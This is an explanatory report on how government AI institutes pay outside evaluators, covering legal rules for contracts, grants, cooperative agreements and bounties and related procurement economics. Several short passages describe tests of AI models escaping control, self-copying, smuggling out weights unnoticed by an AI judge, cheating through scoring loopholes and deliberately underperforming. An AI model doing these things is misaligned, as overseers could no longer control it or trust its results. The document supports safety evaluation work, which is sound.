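# Choosing between grants, procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and bounties for AI evaluation work

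## What do governments buy from outside AI evaluators, and how can they pay?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, a procedure for running them, and a way of scoring the model's answers or actions. Developers evaluate their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to evaluate them too, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or could escape human control. These bodies do some of the work themselves and pay outsiders for the rest. They can pay by procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or bounty, and the choice affects how much control the government has over the work, how soon it gets the results and how it may use them.

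Government AI institutes buy from outside evaluators because their own staff cannot cover every field in which a model might be dangerous. When Britain's AI Security Institute invited outside submissions in late 2024, it said it wanted to broaden its tests.

### The buyers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. In *Our Research Agenda*, it calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It builds many of its own tests and has also used contracts, grants and a bounty to get outside help.

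The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal agency for standards and measurement, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The European Commission's AI Office, which the EU established in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists evaluating those models among the office's powers. The office has more than 125 staff for all its duties, which range from legal enforcement to promoting robotics, and it has sought contractors to help it assess the risks of models.

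The American centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By 8 November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Existing contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), so government paperwork will use both the old and new terms for some time.

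### What they want from outsiders

For some of the jobs an institute outsources, it is easier to describe a good result in advance than for others. This affects how the institute can pay, because it cannot sensibly make payment depend on a result it cannot describe or check.

Work on a danger usually starts with a risk model, which describes how the harm could come about. It covers who would act, what steps they would have to take, how an AI model could help at each step, and how capable the model would have to be to cause concern. In the tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission sought contractors to hold workshops with AI Office staff and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. UK AISI's team for autonomous systems borrows methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that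 could cause it. The team then splits each dangerous capability into smaller ones that it can test separately. A buyer can specify the topics, the number of workshops and the form of the final document, but not the content, because it is paying the contractor to work out scenarios and thresholds it doesn't yet know.

Test tasks are easier to order because a buyer can specify their subject, number, difficulty, software format and scoring, and can check most of this by running them. Each task sets the model a problem, often in a mock environment of simulated websites and networks, and comes with a scoring rule. UK AISI reports more than 80 automated evaluations of cyber skills and a set of 50 tasks on whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of its tests, an AI system does a legitimate job while trying to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that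 make the model work) without being noticed by a language model acting as judge.

It is much harder to write an order that ensures a task measures the intended ability. A model may earn full marks through a loophole in the scoring, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features a research post on this kind of cheating by agents. Even a sound test may be narrow. UK AISI built a large set of prompts that ask for help with crimes, and used a language model to grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute noted that the test covered only text and single requests, and measured only whether the model complied.

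A scaffold is the software around a model, including tools, prompting procedures and error handling, that lets it act as an agent and carry out a job over many steps. A capable model with a poor scaffold fails at things it could otherwise do, so the evaluator underestimates it. A scaffold is probably the easiest item here to specify, because the buyer can run two scaffolds with the same model on the same tasks and compare the scores. The AI Security Institute sought scaffolds that raise performance in planning, execution and coding, and that work with Inspect, its evaluation software. The Commission wanted something larger and vaguer, an "agentic evaluation interface" that combines software, support for cloud infrastructure and a methodology for complex benchmarks.

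In red-teaming, people try to make a model fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. UK AISI uses a related method it calls expert probing, in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with a model in an open-ended way to find the upper limit of what it can do and the least human help it needs to complete a task. According to the institute's agenda, automated tests are quick but often miss that upper limit. A buyer of either kind of work can specify the effort (which model, how many experts, with what qualifications, for how many days) and the form of the report, but not the findings. The buyer can confirm a successful attack by repeating it. If the experts report that they found nothing, the buyer has trouble telling whether the model is robust or the experts were weak.

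An uplift study tests whether AI helps people, particularly novices, do harmful things they otherwise could not. The usual design compares a group with access to an AI model with a group that has only the internet. UK AISI has planned such studies for cyber attacks and for crime. The buyer can specify nearly the whole protocol in advance, from the number of participants to the marking scheme, but must leave the result open, because a study is worthless if its sponsor pays for a particular answer. There is no settled view yet of what makes a good protocol, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

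A regulator or ministry also needs a reference procedure, which sets out how to run the evaluations and turn their scores into a judgement about risk, so that two teams evaluating the same model reach the same conclusion. The Commission asked for one, along with a reporting template. An institute may also want an outsider to check the procedure it already has. DSIT (2025), the British ministry that UK AISI belongs to, issued a notice for a services contract to review the institute's risk assessment methods. A buyer can specify which headings and cases a procedure must cover, but can only find out whether it works by using it.

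Basic research on measurement is the hardest work to describe in advance. Its questions include how much a model's score would change with a different sample of tasks, and whether success in a test predicts anything outside it. UK AISI has a team for the "science of evaluations", and NIST argued in AI 800-3 that evaluations of language models become more statistically valid when evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse the results. Nobody could have written a specification for that argument beforehand. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, sought new ways to evaluate general-purpose models in a call that was accordingly loose. The text in Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* says projects should contribute to "some of" a list of outcomes, one of which is new methods of assessment.

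Governments can also buy private tests, which are evaluations whose questions the owner withholds from developers and the public. This makes contamination, the inflation of a model's score because test material was in its training data, less likely. The Commission's tender covers both new tools that are "private to the Commission" and work to fit existing public evaluations into its risk framework. The public evaluations cost less, but a high score on them is harder to trust. NIST may also be moving towards private tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models on exclusive data.

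### Four ways to pay

Suppose an institute wants fifty new tasks that test whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The arrangement would be quite different under a grant, a procurement contract, a cooperative agreement or a bounty.

A procurement contract is an enforceable purchase of goods or services for the government's own use. The institute writes the specification, chooses a supplier and pays when it accepts the fifty tasks. If the price is fixed and the tasks take twice as long as the supplier expected, the supplier absorbs the loss. If the institute has agreed to pay for hours or reimburse costs, as buyers often do when they cannot define the product well, the government bears most of that risk. The specification can also be loose. In a notice on Find a Tender, the British procurement site, the buyer described the aim of one contract as helping UK AISI deliver "high quality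 research and evaluations", and gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. When the aim is this general, the buyer relies heavily on choosing a good supplier.

A grant is money given to support a public purpose, with little government involvement in the work. The institute announces a broad subject, such as self-copying by AI models, and a university proposes its own plan for studying it. Once the institute approves the plan, it pays in instalments or as the university spends. The researchers must do the work honestly and account for the money, but they do not usually owe a particular result. They might plan fifty tasks, finish thirty, and write a paper explaining why the other twenty were not worth building. The government still pays in full, and may learn something more useful than what it first had in mind.

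A cooperative agreement is a US form of assistance that resembles a grant in how the money flows and who carries the risk, but the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. Its staff might help choose the scenarios, review the tasks at each stage or share data, so the two sides in effect write the specification together as they go. Cooperative agreements are easily confused with cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory shares staff, facilities or data with a partner but does not pay it. CAISI has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation.

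A bounty is a payment promised to anyone who submits work that meets published criteria. The institute sets the criteria, and the entrants decide how to meet them. The institute pays only for tasks that pass, so the entrants bear the risk of failure, though UK AISI reduced that risk in its own bounty by contributing to computing costs for entrants whose designs it had approved. A prize contest instead ranks the entrants and pays the best. Both carry some risk for the institute, because good people may not enter, or someone may meet the letter of the criteria with a useless task.

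The law partly determines whether a government can use a grant, procurement contract, cooperative agreement or bounty, depending on what the payment is for. Where governments have a choice, four criteria help to compare the options.

Control is the buyer's power to decide what the evaluator makes, change the work while it is under way and refuse a poor result. Speed is the time from the decision to buy until the institute has something it can use, including the competition and paperwork. Developers can release new models within months of each other. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. A test that takes a year to deliver may be too easy for the models then on the market.

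Rights over results cover who owns the tasks, code and data, who may reuse them, and who decides whether to publish them. For a private test, these rights can matter more than the other criteria, because publication cannot be undone.

Independence is the evaluator's distance from anyone with a stake in the findings. An evaluator may be too close to developers. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss what independence to require of evaluators that developers hire. An evaluator may also be too close to the government that pays it. ABC News reported that critics of closer ties between the American centre and the White House fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. An outside evaluator that depends on government money could face similar pressure.

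| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Acceptance of the work, or hours and costs as they arise | The supplier at a fixed price; mostly the government when it pays for hours or costs |
| Grant | Approval of a plan, then instalments or spending on it | The government |
| Cooperative agreement | As for a grant | The government |
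| Bounty | A submission that meets the published criteria | The entrants |

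## When does the law dictate the instrument?

American law requires an agency to use a procurement contract when it is buying something for itself, and allows it to use a grant or a cooperative agreement when it is supporting someone else's work. Britain and the EU make much the same distinction, though neither has the cooperative agreement as a separate legal form.

### The American tests

Congress set the US rules for choosing between procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements in the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, after a federal commission on procurement recommended doing so in 1972. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and rules on complaints about contract awards, gives the history in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006). A Senate committee had complained that some agencies used grants to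 avoid the procurement rules, while others added needless red tape to ordinary grants.

Before an agency applies the 1977 Act, it has to know whether it may give money away at all. Every agency has an inherent power to buy what it needs, but it can make gifts only if a statute authorises assistance, and the 1977 Act does not. NIST has this authority because its founding act, available on govinfo, lets it enter into contracts, grants and cooperative agreements to further that act's purposes.

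The agency then applies the principal purpose test, set out in sections 6303 to 6305 of the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements*. It must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to obtain goods or services for the government's "direct benefit or use". It must use a form of assistance when it mainly wants to help the recipient do something that serves the public, and a federal law authorises that kind of help. The Environmental Protection Agency turns this test into a checklist in *The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977*. The signs of a contract are that the agency writes the specification and the project meets the agency's own needs, while the signs of assistance are that the applicant is doing the project for its own purposes and the agency benefits only incidentally.

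The other test applies only if the answer is assistance. If the agency expects "substantial involvement" in the work, it must use a cooperative agreement. Otherwise, it must use a grant. The Act does not define "substantial", but the Senate committee gave examples, such as collaborative research, or work so novel that federal project management would help. Ordinary oversight does not count because, as GAO notes, an agency has to oversee its grants anyway.

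Section 6303 also allows a procurement contract whenever the agency "decides in a specific instance" that one is appropriate, so an agency that could lawfully make a grant may nearly always buy instead. When the law requires a procurement contract, however, the agency cannot substitute a grant or cooperative agreement, so the legal disputes are about agencies that used one of these when they should have bought.

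Agencies are tempted to do this because assistance comes with fewer rules. Procurement law generally requires full and open competition, in which any supplier may bid. For assistance, the 1977 Act only encourages competition, and the statute behind each programme usually limits who may apply, as Girovasi explains in *Assistance and Acquisition*. Losing bidders for a contract can also protest to GAO. When a small business complained about how the State Department had awarded a cooperative agreement, GAO (2020) dismissed the case as outside its jurisdiction. GAO does hear such complaints when the protester argues that the law required a contract.

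### What happened when an agency chose wrongly

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made the best-documented mistake. It pays rent subsidies to private landlords, and from 1999 it hired public housing agencies to administer its agreements with them. HUD reopened the work to competition in 2011 and reported savings of more than $100 million a year. But losing bidders filed 66 protests, and HUD withdrew the disputed awards. In 2012 it advertised the work again, this time as cooperative agreements, and said it would reject out-of-state applicants wherever a qualified in-state agency applied.

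Several of the excluded agencies protested to GAO, which concluded that these were procurement contracts and recommended that HUD start again. HUD went ahead anyway. The protesters cited evidence that agencies had disregarded GAO's recommendations only ten times between 1997 and 2012, when GAO upheld 1,099 protests. A trial court sided with HUD, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling.

Chief Judge Rader (2014), in *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency*, reasoned that HUD already owed the subsidies to the landlords, so it gave the administrators nothing of value by passing the money through them. Their fees only covered the cost of doing HUD's work. An old HUD budget request also weakened the agency's case, because it described a plan to "procure the services of contract administrators" and free up staff.

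According to HUD's *FAQs* (2024), the department twice tried to run a proper procurement after the ruling but met wide opposition from the housing industry and in Congress, which barred it from reissuing the latest draft. Ten years after the ruling, HUD was still renewing its old agreements and could not add new tasks to them. It was also asking Congress for a law that would let it use cooperative agreements.

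The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, faced a smaller case in the 1990s. A company that had lost a subcontract under one of the department's cooperative agreements sued, claiming that a bureau had used the agreement as a ruse. The department conceded that the subcontracted work mainly met the bureau's own needs and that the bureau should have bought it directly. In *Financial Assistance or Procurement*, a memorandum prompted by the case, Commerce lawyer Sharp (1998) assured officials that their choice of instrument would stand unless it had no rational basis. That assurance now looks too strong, because in the HUD case the appeals court treated the type of agreement as a question of law and decided it without deferring to the agency.

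### Prizes and other transactions

Two other American routes avoid the principal purpose test. One is the prize authority in 15 U.S.C. § 3719, *Prize competitions*, which lets the head of any executive agency award prizes "competitively to stimulate innovation" that could advance the agency's mission. NIST can use this authority as part of the Commerce Department.

An agency offering a prize must publish the rules and the basis for choosing winners, and it cannot announce the prize until all the prize money is in hand or promised in writing. A company can win cash only if it is incorporated in the United States and has its main place of business there, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident. The agency's head must approve any award above $1 million. The government gets no rights in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent.

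This law fits a contest with a fixed prize fund better than an open-ended bounty. An agency that promised $10,000 for every acceptable task, without limiting the number of tasks, could not know how much money it had to set aside. It would need to cap the total, and would probably also need to say how it would choose among acceptable tasks if the money ran short.

The other route is the "other transaction", an agreement that is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement in the usual legal sense, and whose terms the agency negotiates. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the Pentagon can use such agreements without following most of the standard acquisition rules. An agency needs specific permission from Congress to use them. NIST has had it since August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act added "other transactions"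 to the list of agreements NIST may make. The Secretary of Commerce must report to Congress every year on when NIST used the power and why it was necessary, according to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile.

NIST also has experience with other transaction agreements. Its *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) offered them for semiconductor research, for up to five years, but under a separate authority that covers only that field. For AI evaluations, CAISI would rely on the general authority from 2022, which covers whatever is "necessary in the conduct of its work".

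### The British and European rules

In Britain the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers contracts above a set value for the supply of goods, services or works to a public body in return for payment. A true grant falls outside the Act because the public body receives no goods, services or works in return. The Act also exempts some contracts, including those for research and development services that are meant to benefit the public, as long as the contract does not also cover goods or works. An exempt contract is still an enforceable purchase, but the buyer does not have to follow the Act's procedures when choosing the supplier.

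If the work is not exempt, a narrower provision of the Act still lets a buyer award a contract directly, without a competition, for a prototype or another novel product or service that a supplier develops at the buyer's request for research or testing. A new kind of evaluation could qualify, but a set of multiple-choice questions much like existing ones probably could not.

British government grants are subject to lighter rules than procurement contracts. The government's functional standard for grants makes competition the default, and officials must justify a direct award. They must also have a business case and a written agreement, and must monitor the spending.

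Grants can also fall under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. A subsidy is, roughly, public money that gives a particular enterprise an economic advantage and could affect competition or investment. An "enterprise" is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, so a body can be an enterprise for some of its activities and not for others. A university that does independent research and publishes it is usually not acting as an enterprise. A start-up that sells AI evaluations is acting as one, and a grant to build a benchmark could give it an advantage over its rivals. The institute would then have to check the grant against the Act's subsidy principles, unless the sum was small (the main exemption allows a business up to £315,000 over three financial years). A contract at a market price avoids this problem because the supplier gets no more than its work is worth.

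The EU's Financial Regulation, recast in 2024, governs how the Commission spends the EU budget. Under a contract, the Commission pays a price for a supply or service. A grant is legally a donation, given to support either an action that furthers an EU policy or the operation of a body that does so. A prize is a reward given after a contest, and its amount may not depend on what the winner spent.

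A European grant generally needs a legal act establishing the spending programme, such as the one behind Horizon Europe. The recipient must not profit from the grant and normally shares the cost, although Horizon Europe can fund research projects in full. These conditions would put off a commercial evaluator that expects a margin, so a contract is the natural choice for such a firm, whatever the Commission's purpose.

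### The same benchmark, private and public

Suppose an institute wants 300 questions that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on dangerous viruses. In the first version of this project, the institute keeps the questions secret and uses them to test models before release. In the second, the evaluator publishes them, with the scoring software, for anyone to use.

For CAISI, the private version is a purchase. A close precedent is GAO's *Council on Environmental Quality and Office of Environmental Quality* (1986). At the EPA's request, the National Academy of Sciences had proposed a study of methods for estimating the benefits of pesticides, and the council wanted to fund it through a cooperative agreement. GAO replied that the study was mainly meant to help regulators, so it required a contract. The council had asked before signing anything, so nobody had to undo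 an award. If an academy's study of methods was a purchase, a set of secret questions for the government's own tests surely is too. This holds even if the supplier is a university, and even though the work is research. As Sharp's memorandum pointed out, government guidance since 1978 has rejected choosing the instrument on either basis.

The public version is harder to classify. A 1982 ruling described in GAO's manual favours assistance. The Department of Energy had used a cooperative agreement to develop a prototype solar power unit, and GAO approved because the main aim was to bring the technology to market early, even though the government might eventually use it. CAISI could similarly argue that it wanted to give the whole field a better test and would be only one user among many.

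Publishing the results does not by itself settle which instrument the law requires. In the 1990s a non-profit group offered to survey federal employees about their health insurance plans. The results were to be public, and the government's personnel office helped organise the survey but paid nothing for it. GAO (1994) still held that the office should have used a procurement contract, because it had a statutory duty to study the plans and inform employees about them, and had used its influence to get a survey that did this.

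For an open benchmark, the legal question is therefore whether CAISI would be supporting other people's work or getting an outsider to do its own. NIST's founding act supports treating the benchmark as assistance, because one of the agency's listed functions is to "assist industry in the development of measurements, measurement methods, and basic measurement technology". The case for assistance would be much weaker if CAISI had promised to publish that specific benchmark by a certain date and then paid a university to write it.

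In Britain, the private version is a contract, and it is unclear whether the research exemption applies. Almost anything a government buys benefits the public in some loose sense, so arguing that safer AI does too may not be enough, and writing questions by a known method may not be research at all. Following the Act's procedures would be safer. The public version could be a grant or a contract. If it is a contract and the work really is research, publishing the result makes a good case for the exemption.

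The Commission would likewise buy the private version. It could fund the public version through a contract, a prize, or a grant if a spending programme covers the subject. It has used both a tender and a Horizon Europe call for related work.

| Buyer | Private benchmark | Published benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Contract; possibly a prize or other transaction | Grant or cooperative agreement if the main aim is to support the field; otherwise as for the private version |
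| UK AISI | Contract, probably under the full Procurement Act | Grant, or a contract that may be exempt as research |
| European Commission | Contract | Contract, grant or prize |

### How much agencies can choose by describing the purpose

Many projects serve both the government and the public. In a 2004 review of EPA grants, GAO found some that benefited both and that the agency could arguably have awarded as either grants or contracts. In its 1981 report *Agencies Need Better Guidance For Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, And Cooperative Agreements*, GAO blamed vague guidance for many wrong choices. Sharp's examples show how small the difference can be. An agency is buying a service when it pays someone to convert its old data files, but in Sharp's view it is assisting the public when it pays to bring users together to advise it on how to store and share its data.

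Officials can use this vagueness. "CAISI needs 300 questions to test new models" describes a purchase, and "CAISI invites proposals to advance the measurement of biological risk" describes support, though the same laboratory might answer both with the same questions. In the health survey case, GAO conceded that agencies often have "considerable control" over whether they need a contract, through how they structure an arrangement. Changing the wording is not enough, though, because GAO and the courts look at who needed the work, who shaped it and who will use it, and they read old budget requests. To make a grant that would survive a challenge, CAISI would have to let the recipient pursue its own research aims and accept that the questions might not be the ones it wanted.

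Many questionable grants will never be challenged, because someone with an interest in the contract has to complain. Such complaints are becoming more likely in AI evaluation as more firms sell the service.

An institute can also divide the work. It could fund a university to develop and publish the method, with a few sample questions, and separately buy 300 secret questions written by that method. It would then need a contract only for the questions it keeps. The 1977 Act expressly allows different instruments for different parts of a jointly financed project that draws on more than one programme or appropriation. Sharp reads this as a general permission to mix instruments.

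## What does research on public contracting predict and find?

Economists have long studied how a government should pay for work it cannot fully describe, mostly prisons, roads, weapons or software. The theory applies fairly well to AI evaluation because it depends on what a buyer can describe and check rather than on the type of product. The empirical findings apply less well because many studies measure patents or later sales, and a good test may lead to neither.

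### Quality that the contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that can either run a service, such as a prison, with its own staff or pay a contractor to run it. The contract names a basic service and a price, but nobody can list in advance everything that might come up, such as a cheaper way to guard the prison at night.

The manager who runs the service can work on cutting costs or on improving quality. Effort e on costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on quality adds β(i), after its own costs. If B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service, society's benefit B and the manager's cost C are:

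B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Both sides can observe these changes, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot reward or forbid them.

The best levels of effort for the two sides together maximise c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. A contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without permission, so it keeps all the savings, c(e), and bears none of the harm to quality, b(e). To profit from better quality, it has to ask the government for more money, and in the model they split the gain, β(i), equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

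Suppose a supplier has agreed a fixed price for fifty tasks that test whether a model can copy itself. It could turn one script into thirty nearly identical tasks, which would take £5,000 of effort, save £10,000 and make the tasks worth £8,000 less to the institute. The supplier would gain £5,000, but the two sides together would lose £3,000. This wouldn't break the contract, which asks for fifty tasks. The supplier could also make the scoring harder to cheat, which would take £6,000 of effort and be worth £10,000 to the institute. But it would have to do the work before bargaining over payment, and could then expect only £5,000, so it doesn't start.

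A government employee in the model gets a smaller share of either gain, because the government could hire someone else to carry out part of the idea. Employees therefore cut costs less and invent less. The more damage cost-cutting does to quality, the stronger the case for keeping the work in-house.

The model assumes that the harm from a shortcut never exceeds the savings, which Hart and colleagues acknowledge is an important assumption. This assumption looks doubtful for evaluations. Skipping the second check of an answer key saves a few days' pay, but a wrong key could lead an institute to underestimate a dangerous model. But the basic model also leaves out competition between contractors, which would usually strengthen the case for hiring one. A supplier that hopes for another contract has a reason to protect its reputation. That incentive depends on buyers finding out about bad work,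 and a flaw in a test can go unnoticed for a long time.

### A target that moves

An institute could respond by writing a longer contract. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) treated the design as a cost to the buyer. A thorough design means fewer changes later, but it takes time and expertise to write.

The form of payment affects what happens when the design turns out to be wrong. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps whatever it saves and so works economically, but each change has to be negotiated with a supplier that already has the job. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easier but gives the supplier little reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis concluded that cost-plus contracts are preferable for more complex projects.

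*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis) analysed bids for highway paving and estimated that the cost of adapting the contracts averaged about 10% of the winning bid, which would be £20,000 on a £200,000 contract. The distortions that had most concerned procurement researchers, such as private information and local market power, were much smaller. The share is probably higher for AI evaluation, because paving is a mature trade, while AI systems can become more capable during the contract.

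How the buyer chooses the supplier matters too. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Their results suggest that auctions may do badly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete and few bidders are available. An auction can also discourage the buyer and the builder from talking, which deprives the buyer of the builder's advice on the design. These problems could easily arise with a test of dangerous laboratory skills, which only a few groups can write. A public buyer has less freedom than a property developer to pick a firm and negotiate, but it can consult suppliers before it fixes the specification.

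Suppose a new model solves forty of the fifty tasks halfway through the work, and the institute wants harder ones. It can ask for them the same day if it pays by the hour, but it has to negotiate under a fixed-price contract and can only suggest the change under a grant. With a bounty, it would have to rewrite the published criteria, which is unfair to entrants who have already started.

### Paying for what can be counted

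Even if the target doesn't change, a payment can misdirect an evaluator's effort. Hart and colleagues credit Holmström and Milgrom, who began work on the subject in 1991, with showing that strong incentives to pursue one objective can lead people to neglect others.

An evaluator has to divide its time between writing tasks and checking that they measure the right thing. The institute can count the tasks immediately but may need months to judge their quality. If the institute pays £2,000 per task, the evaluator earns nothing for time spent checking, and raising the price to £3,000 makes checking even less attractive. A higher price can therefore lead to more tasks of lower quality, and the institute may do better to pay for time and rely on the evaluator's professional standards. This is an economic argument for a grant or an hourly contract, although both can look lax compared with payment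 by results.

The institute can also try to measure the neglected part of the work. It could withhold some of the payment until another team has checked the tasks, or until its own staff have used them for six months. But a badly chosen measure makes things worse. If the institute pays only for tasks that current models fail, the easiest way to earn the money is to write ambiguous questions or supply an incorrect answer key, since no model will get those tasks right.

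Grants do not remove the problem, because grant-holders have other incentives. University researchers build careers on publications, so they have much more reason to invent a new method than to keep last year's test software running.

### Prizes, patents and research contracts

The economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in 1983, and much of his comparison depends on what officials and inventors each know. With a patent, the market determines what an invention is worth, which helps if inventors can judge its value better than officials can. With a prize, officials have to set the value but don't have to pick the inventor, and too many people may work on the same problem. A research contract lets officials limit this duplication if they can tell which researcher to hire, but an institute that wants a new kind of test may not know who could build it.

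Patents are of little use for AI evaluations. An inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, which would be a problem for a test that is meant to stay private, and the government is often the main customer anyway.

Prizes and contracts can also work together. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021) considers a government that wants a good idea developed and then carried out cheaply. The government cannot verify how hard the innovator worked, and it does not know what the project would cost each firm. It can reward the innovator with cash or with an advantage in the competition for the follow-on contract. In the best scheme, it relies mainly on the follow-on contract and favours the innovator when the idea's value exceeds a threshold. In the paper's 2017 draft, it also puts the innovator at a disadvantage when the value falls below that threshold.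 The idea's value is the best available sign of effort, so making the contract depend on it gives innovators a reason to work harder.

An institute could follow this by inviting designs for a new test and giving the best designer an advantage in the competition to build and maintain it. The institute would need to recognise a good design, and the procurement rules would have to allow the advantage. The designer would also need to believe that a follow-on contract was coming, which is hard to promise when budgets change every year.

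### One contractor or eight entrants

Suppose an institute wants a reliable method for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests, and any competent team has a 20% chance of finding such a method. If n teams work independently and each has a chance p of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, the chance of success is 20% with one contractor and 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, with eight entrants.

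This takes up to eight times the total effort, and each additional team helps less. The second adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success, and the eighth adds about four. The institute could instead hire one team at a time and stop at the first success. With a limit of eight teams, its chance of success would still be 83%, but it would need only about four attempts on average. This would be slower, because eight attempts of three months each could take two years.

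The calculation also assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. In practice they might all use the same AI model to draft their tasks, or misread the same sentence in the criteria. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a problem that makes every team fail, and otherwise each team independently has a 40% chance of success. A single team's overall chance is still 20%. But the chance that at least one of eight teams succeeds is now only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁸), or about 49%, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50%.

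| Number of teams | Chance of at least one success, independent failures | Chance with a 50% risk of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% |

After the first few entrants, the institute would gain more from clearer criteria or a team with a different method than from more teams of the same kind.

More rivals may also lower each team's chance of success, because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. If competition among eight independent teams cut each one's chance from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one success would fall from 83% to 57%.

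Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured this effect in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a site where programmers solve algorithm problems in 75-minute sessions. TopCoder divides entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gives every room the same problems. Some rooms are smaller, partly because some people who sign up don't appear, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem, after adjusting for entrants' skill.

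Each additional rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The best score in the room hardly changed, which suggests that the benefit of another attempt roughly offset the loss of effort. Each additional rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems that belonged to a single field and had a standard approach, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several fields. One of these harder problems asked for the chance of scoring in a basketball game and required both geometry and graph theory; 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

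For AI evaluation, this is a modest reason to invite many entrants when nobody knows the right approach, and fewer when the work is routine. The effects are small and come almost entirely from rooms of 15 to 20 people, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if eight entrants replaced one contractor. TopCoder could also score each program automatically. An institute can score a scaffold the same way, but it can't automatically check whether a test measures the right ability.

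The best score matters most to a buyer that needs one excellent answer, while the average matters more to a buyer that needs fifty sound tasks. Adding competitors lowered the average on both types of problem. A bounty that pays for every acceptable entry may avoid some of this loss, because one entrant's success does not stop another from being paid unless the money runs out.

The strongest entrants may respond to more competition differently from the rest. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,796 contestants in 774 TopCoder software contests that assigned rivals at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers a theoretical explanation, which is that the top rival is likely to be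 better in a larger field, so a strong contestant has to work harder to win. An institute that mainly wants work from a few top experts therefore has less reason to worry about attracting many entrants. But the TopCoder contestants had already decided to take part, and whether a busy security specialist would enter at all depends on the pay they could expect.

### Open calls and specified topics

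The best recent evidence on how tightly a government should specify research comes from the US Air Force. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of competition in the Air Force's research programme for small businesses. In conventional topics, the Air Force asked for something highly specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also ran open topics, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025.

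Officials judged both kinds of application the same way. Three evaluators scored each one separately, and the available budget determined the score a firm needed to win. Firms just above and just below that score should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an award from the programme before.

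Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. There was weak evidence that conventional awards made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which the Air Force regarded as a sign of dependence.

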